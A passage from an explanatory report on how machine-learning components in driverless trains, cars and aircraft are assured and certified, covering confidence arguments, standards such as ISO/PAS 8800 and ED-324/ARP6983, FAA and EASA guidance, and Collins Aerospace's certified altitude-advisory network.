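The method for the driverless train uses a list of 22 concerns, such as inaccurate labels and unreliable behaviour in rare cases. For each concern, the project team writes requirements that a reviewer can check, usually with a threshold, and collects evidence that the system meets them. Experts have to choose many of the thresholds, because it is often unclear how much a concern affects the safety of the train.

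None of the 22 concerns is about redundant models failing together. Zeller and Schnitzer do not claim the list is complete and recommend extending it where necessary. A team that relied on two networks would need to add joint failure to the list.

### Judging confidence in the argument

A tidy diagram can still contain weak steps. Burton and Herd use another method by Hawkins and colleagues, in which reviewers mark each step that needs its own argument for confidence. The step may concern the context, the evidence or the inference. Take a test that found errors in 0.39% of frames:

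- Context: does fog really appear in 10% of frames in service?
- Evidence: are the labels correct, and are the frames independent?
- Inference: does a low error rate per frame mean that the car will brake in time?

Burton and Herd then grade the uncertainty on a scale adapted from the economist Sheila Dow.

| Level | Source of uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | A person may or may not step into the road |
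| 2 | Limited precision of a measurement | After 3,000 clean trials, the miss rate could still be 0.1% |
| 3 | Incomplete or irrelevant evidence | The test images contain no wheelchair users |
| 4 | Poor understanding of the problem | Nobody can fully define a pedestrian |

Statistics can express the uncertainty at levels 1 and 2, but judgement becomes more important at level 3 and dominates at level 4. For the pedestrian detector, Burton and Herd place the definition of a pedestrian at level 4, where uncertainty may be severe. They also doubt that tests can show how well a system recognises unfamiliar inputs, because such inputs are rare and hard to define.

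Some researchers combine judgements about each step into a single number. Suppose that an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four premises. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all four are true is

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

If the doubts are related, the final number can be anywhere from 80% to 95%. Burton and Herd caution that this number is subjective because the initial values are subjective.

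They recommend repeating the assessment after the system enters service. If experience contradicts an assumption, the operator may have to restrict or withdraw the system until a new argument is ready. Waymo did something similar in its flooding recall.

### The rules in December 2026

ISO/PAS 8800, published for carmakers in December 2024, calls for an assurance argument with evidence from the choice of design, the data, a safety analysis, and verification and validation. The evidence includes representative data and can include proofs. Zeller and Schnitzer note that the standard does not specify which safety requirements an AI system must meet, so experts have to supply them. The railway software standard EN 50716 covers AI only in general terms, in an annex.

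Aviation still lacks a finished standard. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International has been writing one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026, while the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Examples of how to apply it are due in June 2027.

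In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that the draft standard requires developers to write requirements for the learned component, manage the quality of its datasets, verify the trained model and check that it still performs as well on the aircraft's computer. The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and only functions up to assurance level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. A collision-avoidance network rated at level B would therefore fall outside the standard, even though such networks are among the easiest to prove properties about.

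The FAA worries that the draft pays more attention to the development process than to the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them:

- precision
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error
- level of confidence
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
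- completeness of the data

A verification solver could provide evidence on sensitivity. Model diversity is not on the list, but the FAA's general safety guidance already requires applicants to show that redundant systems fail independently.

In June 2026, the FAA released *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report rather than a rule. Besides verification methods, it assesses run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the learned component and can switch to a trusted backup. This approach is close to functional diversity. The report recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

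EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) and systems that work with them (Level 2). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period ended in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to each area of aviation. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as its planned date.

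On 3 June 2026, EASA also released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation that may operate with no person present.

In a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the evidence it expects: defined requirements, representative data, robustness tests, and verification that the model also works on new inputs. It does not mention diverse models. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA is exploring formal methods as an acceptable way to comply, so a proof is optional. They also report that EASA's guidance asks for measurable generalisation bounds, which EASA's MLEAP project found inconclusive for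 deep networks. At first, EASA will accept no learned components at levels A or B.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and to use representative data, and it lets developers achieve robustness through redundancy. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Aircraft makers will meet the duties through aviation law, and EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to them.

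### Learned components approved so far

A learned detector in a car does not need its own certificate. Waymo's driverless cars operate under a safety case that Waymo developed. For the driverless train, Zeller and Schnitzer's project produced and assessed an example safety case. It covered only certain functions and was not for a train in service.

In aviation, EASA expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, under special conditions for individual projects, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA's September 2026 summary of its work on AI mentions no approved system. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues still thought that no certification process for AI-based systems was available.

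The clearest precedent is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose it for a trial because a mistake would do little harm. It has assurance level D, the second lowest, and the pilot always decides whether to follow the advice.

Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper, which sets out the evidence it will accept for this network. It made no concessions for the network being only part of a larger system. The agreement that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe covers the method of showing compliance, not the approval of a finished product, though they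 present the project as proof that a learned component can be certified under existing processes.

The evidence consisted mainly of requirements, data and tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention neither a solver proof nor a second network. The pilot serves as the second channel and has time to reject a bad altitude, whereas the driver of a car with a pedestrian detector has only a second or two to notice that the detector has missed someone.
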